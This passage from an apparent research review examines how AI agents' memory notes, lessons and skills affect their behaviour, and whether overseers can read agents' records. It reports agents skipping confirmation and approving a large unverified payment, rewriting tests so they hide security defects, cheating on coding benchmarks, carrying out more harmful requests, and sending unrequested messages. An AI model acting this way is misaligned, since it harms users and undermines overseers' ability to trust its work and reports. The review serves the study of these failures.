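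One wrong rule from ExpeL was that a task such as "look at the vase under the desk lamp" is complete once the lamp is on and the object is beside it. The agent actually has to be holding the object, as the log behind the rule shows. In that run, the lamp was already on beside a pencil, and the task ended only when the agent picked the pencil up. An agent that followed the rule switched on the lamp next to the vase, declared the task finished and failed.

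In another case, a man called Ronald asked for an Amazon order and a payment request. The agent did both and then texted him, "since the memory item suggests responding". The extra message broke the task's rule against unrequested changes.

Individual cases like these are persuasive, but the 52% total is less certain. The judge blamed an item if the agent's reasoning referred to it, or if the agent's actions matched the item and differed from those in the successful run. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these labels reflect what the agent wrote in its reasoning, not what caused the outcome. An agent's actions can also match an item by coincidence. The researchers could have checked for this by giving the judge failed runs from agents without memory, along with a memory file those agents never saw. Any item the judge blamed would have been a false alarm.

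It is also unclear how much of WikiTrace's further 3.2-point gain came from reading the sources. The linked version also included instructions to check lessons that lacked detail, conflicted or came from failures, and it listed three similar past attempts. Even when the agent opened no source, its runs in the three text-based worlds scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than runs with lessons alone, and it reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the agent being more selective about which lessons it used.

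### Harmless requests, harmful notes

A note can also do harm when everything that led to it was reasonable. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

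The researchers then started a new session with the note, with the raw transcript of the chore, or with no memory. The new tasks had high stakes, and the prompt told the agent to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted. In one task, the user asked the agent to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 questioned the payment in all ten runs. With a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation", it applied the configuration in all ten runs.

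This table gives the share of episodes in which each Claude model took an unsafe action, averaged over 100 everyday and 100 coding scenarios.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Liang and colleagues also compared notes with transcripts in each category of scenario, including tasks where the agent could have run a safety check itself. Notes led to more unsafe actions than transcripts in 57 of the 58 comparisons, and the other was a tie. But Opus 4.8 did about as badly with notes as with transcripts.

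The difference probably arises because a transcript shows what the permission was for, whereas a note often leaves that out. Liang and colleagues write $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ for the situations in which the original interaction $H$ justifies a behaviour, and $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ for those the note $m$ covers. If $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ includes situations outside $\mathrm{sc}(H)$, the agent overgeneralised while writing the note. If the agent acts on the note outside $\mathrm{sc}(m)$, it overgeneralised while reading it. A transcript covers exactly what happened, so any harm from it must come from overgeneralising while reading.

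A second experiment gives evidence that the effect depends on what the notes say, because requests for kindness and requests for rigour moved the agent's judgements in opposite directions. Some users told the agent about a painful event and asked for kindness, while others described how lenient feedback had hurt them and asked for rigour. The agent's notes then affected how it judged the user's later work. After requests for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%. After requests for rigour, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

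The third experiment involved a procedure instead of a preference. Over ten sessions, an agent repaired outdated software tests. The code was correct and locked, so the right repair was to update the test. The agent then faced cases where the test was correct and the locked code had a broken safeguard. For example, one permission check gave an unknown role administrator rights. The table shows how often agents changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect.

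| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

In 79% of the altered tests, the agent kept the test and rewrote the expected answer to match the faulty code, the repair it had learned. Each model wrote only six sets of notes, so the exact rates depend on a few notes. Opus 4.8 hid 8% of defects after five repair sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen.

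Liang and colleagues built these scenarios to provoke failures. In every scenario, the note was loaded but was outside its proper scope. The rates therefore show how strongly a note can influence an agent, not how often it would cause harm in ordinary use.

### Why these notes work when lessons often don't

In *The Memory Trap*, short notes usually had more effect than transcripts, which seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents depend on full histories but often ignore distilled lessons. Sonnet 4.6 was tested in both studies. It was insensitive to edited lessons in Zhao and colleagues' study but was the most affected model in *The Memory Trap*, so the difference must come partly from the notes or from what the researchers measured.

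One explanation is that a standing rule leaves the agent less to work out than vague advice does. The agent can follow "Do not ask for confirmation" by skipping a step, but to follow "refine the search query" it has to think of a better query. Between 69% and 94% of the permission notes from the five Claude models stated a standing rule. When the researchers put a long, unrelated user profile in the memory file beforehand, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer such rules, and its rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%. The notes that still stated a rule led to unsafe actions about 80% of the time.

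But the wording can't fully explain this. Judges rated how broadly each note applied, and even the narrower notes led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. Only 15% of GPT-5.6's permission notes stated a standing rule, yet its notes increased unsafe actions in all four sets of scenarios. These notes all describe a definite choice that the agent also faces in the new task. They also record what this user wants, which the model couldn't have learned in training. By contrast, a capable model may already know what a lesson about searching Wikipedia says.

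The results also depend on what is measured. Liang and colleagues recorded whether the agent took a particular action. Most models almost never took it without memory, so an increase with memory would be easy to see. Task success, the main measure in the experiments on edited lessons, is less sensitive to such changes in behavior.

The safety study by Zhao and colleagues gives this explanation some support, because it used ReasoningBank, one of the systems in which altered lessons had barely affected success. The agents collected lessons only from harmless tasks and then received harmful requests. On a set of web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful requests with lessons and 37% without. The rates were 22% and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 64% and 48% for DeepSeek V3.2. The rate was higher with lessons in all ten comparisons, across five models and two benchmarks. When the researchers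 removed the lessons and lengthened the instructions by the same amount, the rates stayed close to the level without lessons or fell below it.

That control rules out prompt length as the cause, but it put the extra text in the instructions rather than where the lessons had been. Irrelevant lessons in that position might have had the same effect as the original ones. If so, the agents would have been responding to a general message that tasks are there to be completed, rather than following any particular lesson. This would fit both of Zhao and colleagues' studies.

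Some of the increase in unsafe behavior also comes from agents becoming more competent. The researchers read cases in which an agent had become unsafe and sorted them by cause. In up to 39% of these cases, depending on the model and benchmark, the lesson had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, so the agent could complete a request it had previously failed to carry out.

The use of newer models doesn't explain the conflict well. The safety effect appears in GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and in a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters. In *The Memory Trap*, Opus 4.8 took far fewer unsafe actions than Opus 4.7. But on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, the test-repair notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate by 45 percentage points, from 29% to 74%, compared with 19 points for Opus 4.7 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6.

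The notes affected Fable 5 least: it cheated in 18% of runs without them and 19% with them. But these rates count unfinished runs as honest. Among finished runs, its cheating rose from 22% to 34%, though the notes may also have changed which runs finished.

### Lessons that decay with rewriting

The notes in *The Memory Trap* went wrong when the agent wrote them or when it applied them. A lesson can also start out useful and get worse as the agent keeps revising it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 ARC-AGI puzzles it had already solved without memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles and revised the lessons after each solution. After ten rounds of revision, it solved only about 54% of the 19 puzzles.

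The paper's main text and graph show that the model still solved 54% of the puzzles and failed about 46%, although the abstract gives 54% as the failure rate. When the model instead wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, it still solved all 19. It learned from the same solutions both times, so the repeated revision must have caused the damage.

The starting score of 100% makes the loss look somewhat larger than it is, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and it might have failed some of them on another try. A larger test, with ten runs on each of 33 puzzles, gives a better estimate. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 58.5% of attempts without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten.

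Zhang's web page about the study, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, includes some of the lessons. In one task, the solver has to recolour the largest object in a grid. The first version of GPT-5-mini's lesson was to compute a measure such as "max size". After fifty rounds, the lesson referred to the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute" and no longer mentioned size. Another lesson was that tasks involving a change of state might need a heat source, such as a lighter or an oven. That works for boiling but not for freezing, and the lesson no longer distinguished between them.

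To find out which part of the process causes the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do when it updated its lessons.

| How GPT-5.4 kept its memory | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Revise old lessons freely | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
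| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Forbidding edits to old lessons gained about 7 points, and also hiding those lessons gained another 20. This suggests that seeing the old lessons did more harm than editing them, although the researchers call editing in place the most damaging step. The model apparently repeated mistakes from the lessons it saw when it wrote new ones. Even the best version with lessons did worse than the original solutions, which fits the evidence that agents make better use of histories than of lessons.

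A deletion test in an online shopping task provides the direct evidence that a faulty lesson changed behaviour. One stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and removing that workflow raised the success rate. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so length alone doesn't explain the decline.

Newer agents that managed their own memory also declined from their best scores. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, 80% at its peak and 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% to 58% and then to 48%, so it still did better with memory than without it at the end. These declines are probably somewhat overstated, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance.

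### Notes that were wrong from the start

Some notes are false when the agent first writes them. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a reflection after each failed attempt and reads it before the next. They used old logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo doing household tasks in ALFWorld. They measured repetition as the share of reflections after the first that were near copies of an earlier one. From 50 tasks in which the agent had written reflections, they selected 16 in which this share was at least half.

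None of the 121 reflections in these 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the game repeated the correct task at the start of every attempt. The researchers picked the most repetitive cases from an old model, so the result doesn't show how often agents write such notes.

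It also provides little evidence that the notes caused the failures. When Dixit and colleagues wiped the memory before each attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try, compared with seven and eight attempts in the logs. It failed the other 14 in all ten attempts. The two successes suggest that the reflections had hindered the agent, but the researchers didn't rerun those tasks with the reflections, so the improvement could be due to chance.

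The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The results table gives the number of attempts the original agent needed to solve each task, from 2 to 14, but lists none of the 16 tasks as solved. If the numbers of attempts are right, the original agent eventually solved every task despite its false reflections, including 14 that it couldn't solve without memory. That would mean it ignored much of what it wrote.

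Correct notes didn't help much either. GPT-4o mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but solved only two of the 16 tasks. In a separate test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, software extracted the failed actions from the log and gave them to the agent before it wrote its reflection. The share of reflections that named the right object rose to 86%, but the agent solved only three tasks.

### Rules that have expired

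A note can also become false after the agent writes it. In the file-lock experiments, one small model followed outdated notes even when a newer message was in view. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied the case where the agent has to look for the newer message.

The agent inherits six one-line memories about a business and may check the source records of only two. According to one memory, a targeted discount led to a loss of customers and must not be used again. The ban was withdrawn in a later record, but the memory was not updated. The agent sees the later record if it checks that memory's source. Then a competitor cuts its prices, which makes the discount tempting.

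Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI followed the withdrawn ban in 77.3% of 150 episodes. The rate was 74.7% both when Nakayashiki repeated the test with new wording and in a scenario about choosing a supplier. Ten other models made the outdated choice in 63% of episodes.

The agents usually used their two checks on other memories. They checked the source of the ban in only 20% to 23% of episodes, compared with 67% to 73% when Nakayashiki replaced the ban with neutral text. Stating the rule in the note made the agents much less likely to find out whether it still applied.

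Once an agent saw the correction, it nearly always acted on it. In the first two runs, agents that chose to check the ban made the up-to-date decision in all 69 cases, compared with 3 of 231 cases for agents that didn't check. In a separate condition, the software replaced one of the agent's two checks with the record about the ban. The note stayed the same, but up-to-date decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

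The agents were clearly using the note. In episodes where the ban was still in force but missing from the memory, they broke it 32 times out of 150 in the first run and 35 in the second. Roughly 70% of the agents in these episodes had checked the source and seen the ban before choosing. If those agents obeyed it, well over half of the agents that hadn't checked must have chosen the discount. When the note stated the ban, agents that hadn't checked the source almost never chose the discount.

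Following an unchecked rule isn't necessarily a mistake, because most rules in a real memory may still be valid. The experiment doesn't measure how often rules expire. The problem also depends on how many sources the agents can check. When they could check four of the six, they checked the ban's source in 89% of episodes.

Nakayashiki tried to direct the checks better by showing the date of the latest record beside each memory, but this didn't help. Adding one sentence that told the agent to prioritize memories that state a limit on one of the options did help. In a version with three such memories, only one of them out of date, agents with two checks then found the expired ban in nearly every episode, and up-to-date decisions rose from 16 out of 150 to all 150. A similar sentence that prioritized the oldest memories had no effect.

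The test favored the successful rule because the expired ban was on the option that the situation made tempting. If the ban had been on a different option, an agent following the same rule could have used both checks on bans still in force and left the expired one unchecked.

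## Long tasks: does keeping notes improve results

An agent can often do without its notes in a short task, such as the file-lock episodes, because the facts are still in its context. In a long task, the software eventually trims the context, and a supplier's account number from three weeks ago then exists only in the agent's notes, if the agent saved it.

Notes should matter most in long tasks. In tasks built to depend on a stored fact, agents with memory solve most, while agents without it fail nearly all. The evidence is much weaker for open-ended work such as running a business, where the usual tests compare different models rather than agents with and without notes.

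### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has agents run a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices, and sends a helper agent to fill the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens, but the agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens. To compensate, it has a scratchpad, a store that saves each value under a name, and a database it can search by meaning.

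Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Every day it wrote a long summary in its scratchpad, including sales, stock and whether the day had gone well, but it never retrieved any of these summaries. Each one did stay in the context for a while, and Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing it may have helped the model reason. Claude 3.5 Haiku also relied heavily on its scratchpad but sold almost nothing, so how much an agent writes appears to be a poor guide to how well it does.

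The researchers also ran GPT-4o mini with contexts of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. Agents with larger contexts did worse. The agents used their memory tools about equally at all three sizes, although those with smaller contexts might be expected to take more notes. These results are only suggestive, because each size had five runs and the runs varied widely. At the standard size, two of the five made money and the others failed early.

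The paper argues that memory limits don't explain the failures. Across nine models, the average day the context filled up had a correlation of only 0.17 with the average day sales stopped, but nine averages are too few to establish much. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its context filled. This is evidence against the growing length of the input as the cause, but by then the agent's early history had also dropped out of the context.

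The transcripts are better evidence. In a typical failure, on the morning of the expected delivery date, the agent assumed the goods had already arrived and got an error when it tried to stock the machine. A better note of the date wouldn't have helped, because the agent remembered it correctly. Some agents then abandoned the business. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

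The study had no condition without the memory tools, so it can't show whether they improved results. Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, has the same limitation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the new version lasts a full simulated year, adds problems such as dishonest suppliers, and averages each model's score over five runs. Agents have tools for notes and reminders, and the software trims the context at 69,000 tokens, according to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. A model may end the year with more money because it kept better notes or because it negotiated better prices.

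### Playing Pokémon

In 2025, developers streamed agents running on Claude and Gemini as they played early Pokémon games. The games were far too long to fit in the models' context windows, so the agents relied on saved notes and summaries.

Viewers could see what an agent wrote and what it did next, but not what it would have done without the note. Comparing the two models' progress doesn't show whether notes helped, because their agents used different software with different aids. When a newer model gets further, it may be because it is better at reading the screen. The game also stores a lot of information, so an agent that forgets which items it has can open the menu and look.

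A single stream is only one run, however long it lasts. A controlled comparison would be fairly easy because the game can restart from a saved position. Researchers could run many copies from the same point, some with the agent's notes, some with an empty file, and some with one fact in the notes changed, such as the direction of the exit from a cave.

### Tasks that need a stored fact

As in tests of a single note, a benchmark can only show that memory helped if the agent can't get the stored fact anywhere else. The agent must also be able to do the task once it has the fact. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduces MERIT, a benchmark built to meet these conditions.

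MERIT's tasks cover customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, in series of four to six sessions. In one example, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, and the customer asks the agent not to issue it yet. In a later session, the agent has to issue the refund, but the request doesn't give the amount. In the hardest tasks, the amount changes in between, and only the latest one is correct.

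An automated leak check confirms that the required value isn't in the later request or the database the agent can search. No other fact in the series has the same value, so the agent can't get the right value by confusing two facts. Early trials revealed another leak, in which some agents issued the refund in the first session, despite the instruction, and then got credit in the later session because the money had already been paid. The researchers changed the scoring so that a session counts as a success only if the agent completes the task during that session.

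The first experiments used GPT-4.1 mini. Without memory, the model solved none of the tasks that needed a stored fact, in any domain or at any level of difficulty. It solved 83% to 100% of the tasks that didn't need one, which shows it could use the tools. On the easiest memory tasks, every type of memory raised the success rate from zero to between 55% and 100%.

This design also makes it easier to tell whether an agent used a memory. If the agent's refund command contains the correct amount, and that amount was stored only in memory, the agent almost certainly got it from there.

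### When the fact changes

The type of memory made a large difference when facts had changed. This table gives success rates on the hardest tasks, averaged over the three domains.

| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of all earlier sessions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 100% | 97% | 93% |
| List of facts, with old values overwritten | 90% | 97% | 91% |
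| Search over earlier sessions | 72% | 58% | 48% |

A search often returned the old and new values together without marking which was newer. Full transcripts also contain both values, but in order. Rewriting the summary or the list of facts removed the old value before the agent could see it. Adding search to the list made results worse than using the list alone, because the search brought the old values back.

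The rewritten summaries succeeded here, although repeated rewriting ruined GPT-5.4's lessons in the puzzle experiments. They may have held up better because the model rewrote each one only a few times, and because they contained specific facts such as addresses and amounts, which are easier to preserve than a general lesson.

The content of the summaries made a large difference. In an early version, the software made summaries by cutting text off. With these, GPT-4.1 mini solved 0%, 15% and 0% of the hardest tasks in the three domains. With summaries written by a language model, it solved 100%, 70% and 100%. The agent had a summary in both versions, so having one can't explain the improvement.

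Agents often didn't use the right value even when a search found it. In the first experiments, the latest value was in GPT-4.1 mini's context in 55 of the hardest tasks, and the agent used it in 30 of them. Mishra and Mishra call the remaining 45% the ignore rate, but "ignore" is too strong, because an agent that picks the old value has read its memory and chosen wrongly. The software that checked whether the agent used the value also missed some cases where the agent had written it in a different format. A person who reviewed 100 sessions disagreed with the software in seven, and the agent had used the value in all seven.

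Claude Opus 4.8 failed for a different reason. With full transcripts, it completed 75% of the updated customer-support tasks. In the rest, it quoted the right refund but declined to pay it and asked for a supervisor's approval, because the evidence "traces back only to my own confirmation messages". This caution is arguably sensible, since a fraudster might also raise a refund step by step over several conversations, but a benchmark that counts only completed refunds would score it as a memory failure. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all of these tasks with full transcripts and 75% with search. Neither model completed any without memory.

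These rates are imprecise because each combination of domain, difficulty and memory seems to have had only about 20 memory tasks, which gives a margin of error of around 20 points near 50%. When the researchers repeated one search condition with three random seeds, GPT-4.1 mini scored 45%, 90% and 75%. Even so, search clearly scored far lower on changed facts when the domains are combined, and this drop appears in all three models.

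### What memory costs

Agents pay for memory in extra text, so the researchers also calculated the benefit per dollar. They call this cost-adjusted marginal utility:

$$\text{CAMU} = \frac{\text{success with memory} - \text{success without memory}}{\text{cost with memory} - \text{cost without memory}}$$

On the easiest customer-support tasks, the list of facts raised the success rate from 0 to 1 and the average cost of a session from $0.00046 to $0.00066. That is 4,839 extra successes per extra dollar, calculated from unrounded costs. Full transcripts raised the cost to $0.00126, an increase four times as large. The most economical memory in each domain gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much success per dollar as full transcripts.

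The exact figures will change with prices, and they cover only tasks that need a stored fact. If an agent rarely needs one, its memory would still add to the cost of every session but be much less useful. On the other hand, each series had at most six sessions, and the cost of rereading full transcripts grows with the history. Over a year of work, rereading them would compare far worse with using memory, if they fit in the context at all.

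### Checking memory dependence with another model

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out leaks differently in *Mem2ActBench*. They wrote 400 requests that leave out necessary details, such as "book that flight", and scattered those details through earlier conversations. Another language model then tried to fill in the details without seeing the conversations, and the researchers kept only the requests on which it failed. Experts reviewed a sample and judged that 91.3% of the requests depended on memory.

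A task that one model fails may still be possible, since another model might guess correctly. The main tests scored agents out of 100 on filling in the details, with lower scores for leaving out a required value or supplying a wrong one. Agents scored 10.0 without any retrieved memories, 30.7 with the best search, and 53.8 when given exactly the right memories.

Shen and colleagues conclude that search is the main bottleneck, because perfect search would add 23 points. But an agent with perfect search would still fall 46 points short of a perfect score, so more is lost after the memories are retrieved. Some of that loss isn't a failure to use memory, because in many errors the agent made up a plausible value for a detail no one had specified, when it should have kept the tool's default setting. The models, from the Qwen2.5 family, also date from 2024.

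### Comparing memory with the whole history

If an agent does just as well when it can see its entire history, a memory system hasn't improved its results, though it may have saved money. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* proposes that researchers report this comparison as the Context Saturation Gap:

$$\Delta = \text{Score}_{\text{memory}} - \text{Score}_{\text{full context}}$$

Both scores must come from the same model and the same tasks. A large positive gap between them means selecting and organising information helps more than putting everything in the context. The paper proposes this measure but doesn't calculate it for any benchmark. It does check whether well-known memory benchmarks fit in a modern context window. LoCoMo, a popular set of long conversations, has only about 20,000 tokens. Of the five benchmarks the paper lists, only the larger version of LongMemEval, at over a million tokens,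 clearly requires outside memory.

MERIT's results are complete enough to calculate the gap between memory and the full history. On tasks with changed facts, search scored 28 to 52 points below the full history, and rewritten summaries scored 0 to 7 points below it. Memory was much better than no history, but no better than the full history. The only sign of a positive gap was on customer-support tasks that required several facts at once, where GPT-4.1 mini scored 80% with the list of facts and 60% with full transcripts. With about 20 tasks in each condition, that difference could be chance.

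Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AMA-Bench*, found the same pattern in longer records. They collected logs of agents browsing the web, fixing software, querying databases and playing games, averaging 57,000 tokens each, and wrote 2,496 questions about them. Giving the model the full log often produced the best answers, and memory systems designed for conversations frequently did worse. This is probably because a summary can drop the small talk in a conversation, while almost any line in a log of commands and error messages may turn out to matter.

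The researchers' own memory system links each event to its causes and can search by keyword as well as by similarity. It answered 57% of the questions correctly, more than any other memory system they tested. But in AMA-Bench, a model only answers questions about a finished log and never continues the task. A correct answer shows that the fact was still in memory and the model could find it, but an agent might not have looked for the fact or acted on it while working.

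When a task is too long for any model's context window, researchers can't measure how an agent would do with its full history in context. To test whether notes help, they would have to compare agents with and without their notes, resetting the context at the same points for both.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

Unlike a stored fact, which helps with one task, a skill is meant to help with a whole class of tasks. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills stored as folders, each containing written instructions and sometimes scripts or examples. Its 87 tasks include analysing financial filings, estimating flood risk and detecting network intrusions. People had written the curated skills independently of the benchmark.

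For the self-written skills, one session of the agent read the task and wrote instructions for solving that type of problem, without solving it. A new session then attempted the task with only those instructions. The June 2026 version of the paper reports these success rates:

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
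| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Skills that agents wrote themselves lowered success rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while curated skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8. An earlier version of the paper reported an average drop of only 1.3 points for self-written skills, so it helps to name the version when quoting the result.

The reported gain from curated skills is probably larger than a typical user would see, because reviewers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and the researchers chose skills of above-average quality. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length, so part of the gain could come from the presence of extra text rather than its content.

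The losses from self-written skills are harder to explain. Li and colleagues examined twelve runs by Codex and Gemini CLI. In ten of them, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills, so the content of those skills can't explain the lower success rate. The researchers chose runs with extreme results, so other runs may have used the skills more often. Missing runs, which seem to count as failures, explain at most one to three points of the loss. Some of the rest may come from other differences between the conditions.

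Claude Code's result has a clearer problem. Its two sessions shared one trial, and in one task the agent wrote the skill but ended without a finished answer. It had produced a correct file while preparing the instructions, but saved the file in a temporary folder because the prompt told it not to solve the task. That loss came from the process of writing the skill, so it is not evidence about the skill's quality.

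When agents did read their skills, the skills could help or hurt a lot. In a task about the mass of a scanned object, the self-written skill gave the units as millimetres and included a script to convert them. In both attempts, the agent ran the script without questioning it and gave an answer that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. But ten days later, the researchers changed the test to also accept answers that assumed millimetres, so the assumption may have been reasonable.

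The clearest success came on a task about fixing a web page, where Claude Code always succeeded with the skill it had written itself and never with the curated one. This result is misleading because the session that wrote the skill had access to the actual page and listed in the skill the exact components to repair. The second session does seem to have used the skill, but as an answer key. The result gives no evidence that the skill would help with a different page.

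### When generated skills beat handcrafted ones

Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, found a more favourable result using AFTER, a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks. Skills drafted by a leading language model gave a higher overall success rate than handcrafted skills for 12 of 13 models. GPT-5.4's success rate, for example, was 47.6% without skills, 49.0% with handcrafted skills and 50.1% with generated ones.

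The difference arises partly because the handcrafted skills raised success by only about 0.1 points on average across the 13 models, compared with 2.7 for the generated skills. The paper reports an average gain of 2.8 points, which is slightly high because it counts only the type of skill that worked better for each model.

The two types of skill also differed in scope. The handcrafted skill for SQL, a language for querying databases, explains one narrow job: turning an unfamiliar database into structured text. The generated skill is a broad guide to writing queries, speeding them up and running them from Python. A person asked for a broad guide might have done just as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the skill.

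AFTER and SkillsBench don't really contradict each other. In this part of AFTER, the software put the skill in the prompt and called the model once, so the model couldn't overlook it. The skills came from a separate leading model, not the agent being tested. In SkillsBench, the agent had to write its own skill, find it in a later session and decide to open it, and a failure at any of these steps could cancel the benefit.

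Neither comparison tests skills that an agent writes after trying a task and seeing the result. Belikova and colleagues tested this separately, using several systems that revise handcrafted skills after practice tasks. The score was the share of automated checks passed on new tasks. Hermes scored 1.4 points lower after practising on one task but 18.0 points higher after practising on five. EvoSkill improved by 14.9 points on a single practice task but scored 2.7 points lower on new tasks, and it also did worse on new tasks after practising on five.

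A skill can also become too specialised to one job. The researchers revised a skill for handling PDF files using either project managers' tasks or data scientists' tasks. The two versions raised success on new tasks from the same job by 11.7 and 6.2 points. When the researchers used each version on the other job's tasks, success fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Both versions covered the same file format and started from the same text, so the agents were evidently affected by what the skills contained.

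## What the findings mean for oversight that reads agents' records

People who oversee AI agents often read what the agents write. A monitor, usually another language model, may check an agent's reasoning before allowing an action, and an engineer may open an agent's memory folder to find out why it did something strange. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), calls a system monitorable to the extent that people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence whether it is doing what they intended, and records are a large part of that evidence.

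The argument for reading them has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents write down what guides their actions.
2. People or monitors can understand the text.
3. So reading the text reveals what the agents will do.

The notes in the experiments so far mostly satisfy the second premise, since they are in ordinary English. The first premise is weaker because it combines two claims, that whatever guides the agent appears in its records and that whatever appears in its records guides the agent. Write-only memory contradicts the second claim. When GPT-5.2 could ask for stored lessons, it never did, so the lessons were readable but did not guide it.

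Even if the first claim still held, unused notes would matter when notes conflict. Suppose one file tells an agent to ask before every payment and another tells it that small payments need no approval. An overseer who doesn't know which file the agent acts on can't predict whether it will ask before making a small payment. If neither file affects its decision, something else does, and the agent may not have written that down.

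Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measure legibility and coverage separately. Legibility roughly corresponds to the second premise, and coverage to the first half of the first premise. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways that reading a trace can fail: the text may lack the necessary information, it may be hard to understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text. The list doesn't include text that the agent doesn't use. This omission makes sense if the reader only wants a warning, because a note can give a correct warning without affecting the agent.

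### Causal and diagnostic records

A record is causal if changing it changes the action. It is diagnostic if it predicts the action. For a record $N$ and an action $A$, the two properties are

$$\text{causal:}\quad P(A \mid \mathrm{do}(N=n)) \neq P(A \mid \mathrm{do}(N=n'))$$

$$\text{diagnostic:}\quad P(A \mid N=n) \neq P(A \mid N=n')$$

for at least one pair of texts $n$ and $n'$. The first line describes an intervention. In the second, the agent writes the text itself, and the reader compares runs with different texts. A record can have either property without the other.

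| | Predicts the action | Doesn't predict the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing it changes the action** | The memory that banned a discount. Agents that hadn't checked its source almost never chose the discount. | The word "Noted." in place of Qwen3.5-9B's old replies. It reduced violations, but it is the same word whatever the agent does next. |
| **Changing it doesn't change the action** | An agent that is going to skip the tests anyway writes "tests not needed here". | An agent saves "be thorough" after every job and never opens the file again. |

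The examples in the bottom row are invented. The one on the left shows how a note can predict an action without causing it. When the model reads the task, something in its computation inclines it to skip the tests. That inclination produces both the note and the later decision. Deleting the note leaves the inclination in place.

The maze agent probably wrote sentences of this kind. In Okcu and colleagues' data, its choice had nearly always settled before it announced a move, typically 523 tokens earlier. The announcement therefore predicts the move very well but probably comes too late to cause it, although the transplants showed that earlier parts of the same trace do affect the move.

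How much a reader can learn about an agent from its records also depends on what the reader already knows. Devstral-small usually reproduced a bug before fixing it, with or without a plan. A plan that includes this step predicts what the agent will do, but an engineer who knows the model's habits learns nothing from that step.

Asking an agent what it believes isn't a reliable substitute for reading its notes. In three of the maze agent's failures, the model chose a direction even though it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way. Mouseli and Moayedi switched off their models' reasoning and asked whether a file was locked. The answers were of limited use for predicting the next command, and the answer and the command depended on different parts of the prompt.

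### A thousand runs

Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000 times, and in 20 of those runs it does something seriously wrong, such as deleting a customer's data. A reviewer who doesn't know the outcomes reads the notes from every run and flags the ones that look worrying.

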